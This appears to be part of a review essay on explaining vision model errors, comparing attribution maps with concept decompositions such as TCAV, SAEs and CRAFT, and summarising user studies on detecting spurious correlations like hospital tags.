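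An error can also arise after the model has represented everything correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several VLMs attended to the relevant part of the image even when the answer was wrong. They conclude that the models often perceive the evidence without using it. Attention alone can't establish this, because a model can attend to a walking frame and represent it as a wheelchair. But when they used the models' attention to highlight the relevant regions, accuracy improved in all the model families they tested. Highlighting would probably do less for a model that had firmly mistaken one object for another, so the improvement gives their explanation some support. It also shows that a map can help correct errors without identifying any concept.

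The walking frame case from Lim and colleagues fits the argument for concepts well. LLaVA-Next attended to the frame, so an attention map would have looked right. A debugger who saw the frame highlighted in a map for the word "sitting" might have suspected that the model mistook it for a wheelchair, but couldn't have ruled out that the model recognised the frame and associated it with sitting.

Sometimes the output itself shows what the model took the region for. In one of the EAGLE examples, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard that wasn't in the picture, and the map highlighted a surfboard. A concept would add little here, because the answer and the map together already show that the model mistook the surfboard for a snowboard. Concepts are more useful when the answer doesn't show what the model took the region for, as with "sitting".

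### What maps do better

An attribution map can highlight an object even if no dictionary has a concept for it. For example, a map can mark a patient's unusual medical device, while a decomposition has to describe it with the nearest available words or latents. Maps also work on a single image from any field, without a collection of similar images to train an SAE on.

An attribution map is computed for a particular output, so there can be separate maps for "sitting" and "standing". A concept decomposition of the image encoder in a LLaVA-type model is the same whether the question is about a person's posture or the colour of their coat, so someone has to connect it to the answer through attention weights or ablation.

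Some causes of errors are easier to find as image regions than as concepts. In another EAGLE example, a VLM failed to recognise a spoon that lay partly under a fork. Removing the head of the fork from the picture made the model recognise the spoon. A decomposition would have correctly listed "fork", so a search for incorrect activations would have missed the problem.

Chen, Guo and colleagues also measured how often they could correct a wrong yes-or-no answer by removing at most 10% of the image regions. On all three models, EAGLE succeeded about twice as often as the best competing map method. But the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the regions. As with ablation, random removals of the same size would be a useful control.

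### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

To test whether an explanation reveals a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such models for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class so that the model would learn to rely on this signal. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class with the signal. For a normal model, this figure had to be below 10%.

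They then compared each map with a mask that covered only the signal. The table shows the average similarity for images with a hospital tag. Guided Backprop is a variant of the input gradient that passes only positive values back through the network.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
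| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods found the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model ignored it. For dogs, the maps matched the tag almost equally well in both cases, and the input gradient matched it better in the normal model than in the faulty one. Some of the similarity between map and mask may come from the large areas where both are blank. Even so, a bright tag on a map is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. All four methods were poor at showing that a model relied on blur.

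An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from the faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps don't reveal a signal the user doesn't know about. By their rule of thumb, 0.35 to 0.39 is a weak similarity, so many of the maps did differ. But the auditor would need a normal model to notice this, and the maps still wouldn't show a tag that wasn't in the images.

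#### TCAV and the user study

The same study tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. TCAV measures whether a classifier is sensitive to a concept that the user supplies:

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and other images that don't.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two groups. The direction that separates them becomes the concept vector.
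3. For each image of a class, TCAV calculates whether the class score would rise if the activation moved slightly in that direction.
4. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would rise.

TCAV detected the reliance on tags and stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but not the reliance on blur. When they tested only the other concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the faulty and normal models. TCAV was less likely than the attribution maps to wrongly flag a normal model as faulty.

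Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed |
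|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed participants who used TCAV tended to reject the faulty model. TCAV's advantage was modest, since these participants rated the faulty model just one point below the normal one. All three explanations made uninformed participants more doubtful of the faulty model, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3, but not enough to make them reject it.

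### What people do with a good map

The group's 2020 study was more encouraging about the maps themselves. Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images learned the shortcut and could distinguish empty skies from bamboo with 97% accuracy. They then compared maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask of the background. Thirteen methods had a similarity between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 in a second comparison, but the mask used there came partly from each method's own map of an empty background.

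Some methods that change how gradients pass backwards through the network, such as Guided Backprop, produced maps that hardly changed when the researchers reset the network's later layers to random values. A map that doesn't depend on those layers can't show how the network reached its decision. This is a reason to be wary of Guided Backprop's high scores on the hospital tag, because it may mark a conspicuous object whether or not the model uses it.

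In a study with 54 participants, people were uncertain in their decisions even when the attribution maps were good. They gave the network that relied on backgrounds a median rating of 2 with the input gradient and SmoothGrad, and 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended the network. Participants rejected networks trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

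*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether better maps would solve this. Users with machine-learning experience had to choose between a model that detected buses and trains and one that had learned from wrong labels to detect cars, vans and trucks. The study included artificial "oracle" maps, which followed simple rules and made the answer almost obvious. Users chose correctly 67.8% of the time without maps, 75.6% with oracle maps and 48.9% with SmoothGrad maps. Neither type of map changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

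The oracle maps helped people describe the faulty model. About 42% of those who saw them mentioned its behaviour on cars and other vehicles, compared with 17% of those who saw no maps. But users interpreted the same maps in very different ways. A named concept leaves less room for interpretation, which may be why TCAV helped in the 2022 study. However, a clear name can also make a wrong explanation more convincing.

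### Problems with concept explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that concept explanations depend heavily on the images used to define the concepts. They explained the same scene classifier with labelled images from two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts that appear in both, such as "ceiling" and "rock", they trained one TCAV vector on each collection. The vectors identified their concepts well within their own collection, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Another method, which names individual neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection, with one neuron changing from "pool table" to "horse".

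They also found that many concepts were harder to recognise than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", all of which were harder for a simple classifier to detect than bathrooms. If a model can't reliably detect a shower, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their showers. The researchers tested how recognisable the concepts were using features from a different network from the one they were explaining, so the result suggests that the explanations may be wrong but doesn't prove it.

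Their third finding concerns the length of an explanation. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when shown 8 concepts and 56.8% when shown 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images instead, though the variation between participants was much larger than this difference. Most participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. SpLiCE's lists of 5 to 20 concepts are within this limit, but the hundreds of active features in Sparse CLIP are not.

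### What carries over to decompositions

Unlike TCAV, which tests a concept the user already suspects, a decomposition proposes concepts itself. It could therefore draw attention to a hospital tag that nobody had thought to test, if its dictionary has a concept for tags. That would remove the main limitation of TCAV in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. But they didn't test a decomposition, so their results don't show whether an uninformed user would notice "tag" in a list of twenty concepts or understand why it mattered.

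If an image contains no tag, neither an attribution map nor a decomposition should show one. To find the tag, an auditor would have to decompose the training images of the affected class. Attribution maps of those images might also mark the tag, but the auditor would have to notice the pattern across maps. A concept profile adds up the weight of "tag" over the whole class, wherever the tag appears in each image. Neither a common "tag" concept nor a bright tag on a map proves that the model relies on tags.

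TCAV had difficulty with blur, perhaps because the networks didn't represent it along a single direction, and a decomposition could have the same difficulty. A VLM trained on captions might do better, since SpLiCE's concepts for ordinary photographs included "closeup" and "macro shot". SAEs are likely to share TCAV's dependence on example images, because they learn their concepts from one collection of images and those concepts are named using another. SpLiCE defines its concepts with a word list instead, and depends on that list in a similar way.

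The models in the 2022 study were image classifiers, either a small six-layer network or ResNet-50. They didn't generate text or combine a picture with a question. A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that test decompositions and attribution maps on the same VLM errors.

Such a test could follow Adebayo and colleagues' design. Researchers could fine-tune a VLM to answer "sitting" whenever a picture shows a walking frame, then give some users attribution maps, some concept decompositions and others only the model's answers. The users would have to describe the fault and predict the model's answers on new pictures. Including a normal model would show how often users of each method reported a fault that wasn't there. Researchers could also plant a fault that no concept in the dictionary describes, to keep the test from favouring concept decompositions.

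### Locating each concept in the image

Researchers don't have to choose between the two approaches, because an attribution map can be split into concepts. Suppose an SAE approximates the vector of patch p as zₚ = Σⱼ hₚⱼdⱼ + eₚ, where hₚⱼ is the activation of latent j, dⱼ is its vector and eₚ is whatever the dictionary leaves out. If gₚ is the gradient of the output score with respect to zₚ, then

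gₚ·zₚ = Σⱼ hₚⱼ(gₚ·dⱼ) + gₚ·eₚ.

The left side is the patch's value in a simple attribution map. The right side divides this value into one contribution per concept, plus a remainder for everything the dictionary missed. An invented patch on the walking frame might contribute to the lead of "sitting" over "standing" as follows:

| Part of the patch vector | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Wheelchair" | +0.5 |
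| "Walking frame" | −0.2 |
| Remainder | +0.1 |
| Total shown by the map | +0.4 |

The map shows only that the patch supports "sitting". The division suggests that the wheelchair concept is responsible and that the walking frame concept counts against the answer. The remainder indicates how much of the patch's influence the dictionary can't explain. Gradients describe only small changes, so the debugger would still have to remove the wheelchair concept to confirm its effect.

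CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines concept decomposition with attribution maps for image classifiers. It cuts images of one class into crops and uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find concepts in their activations. To estimate each concept's importance, it varies the concept weights at random and measures how much of the variation in the class score each concept accounts for. It then traces the concept weights back to the pixels to produce a map for each concept. If a concept looks mixed, CRAFT can split it by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer.

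Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't need a separate dictionary. It builds on a method that distributes an output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. To map a single concept, it keeps only the share that passes through one channel of a chosen layer and sets the other channels' shares to zero. People can name the channel from images in which it contributed strongly to the output, which may not be the images that activate it most. However, a channel may respond to several unrelated things, in which case its map will combine them.

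Locating a concept in a transformer also requires caution, because the map of an image-wide latent shows where the encoder stores the information rather than where the object is.
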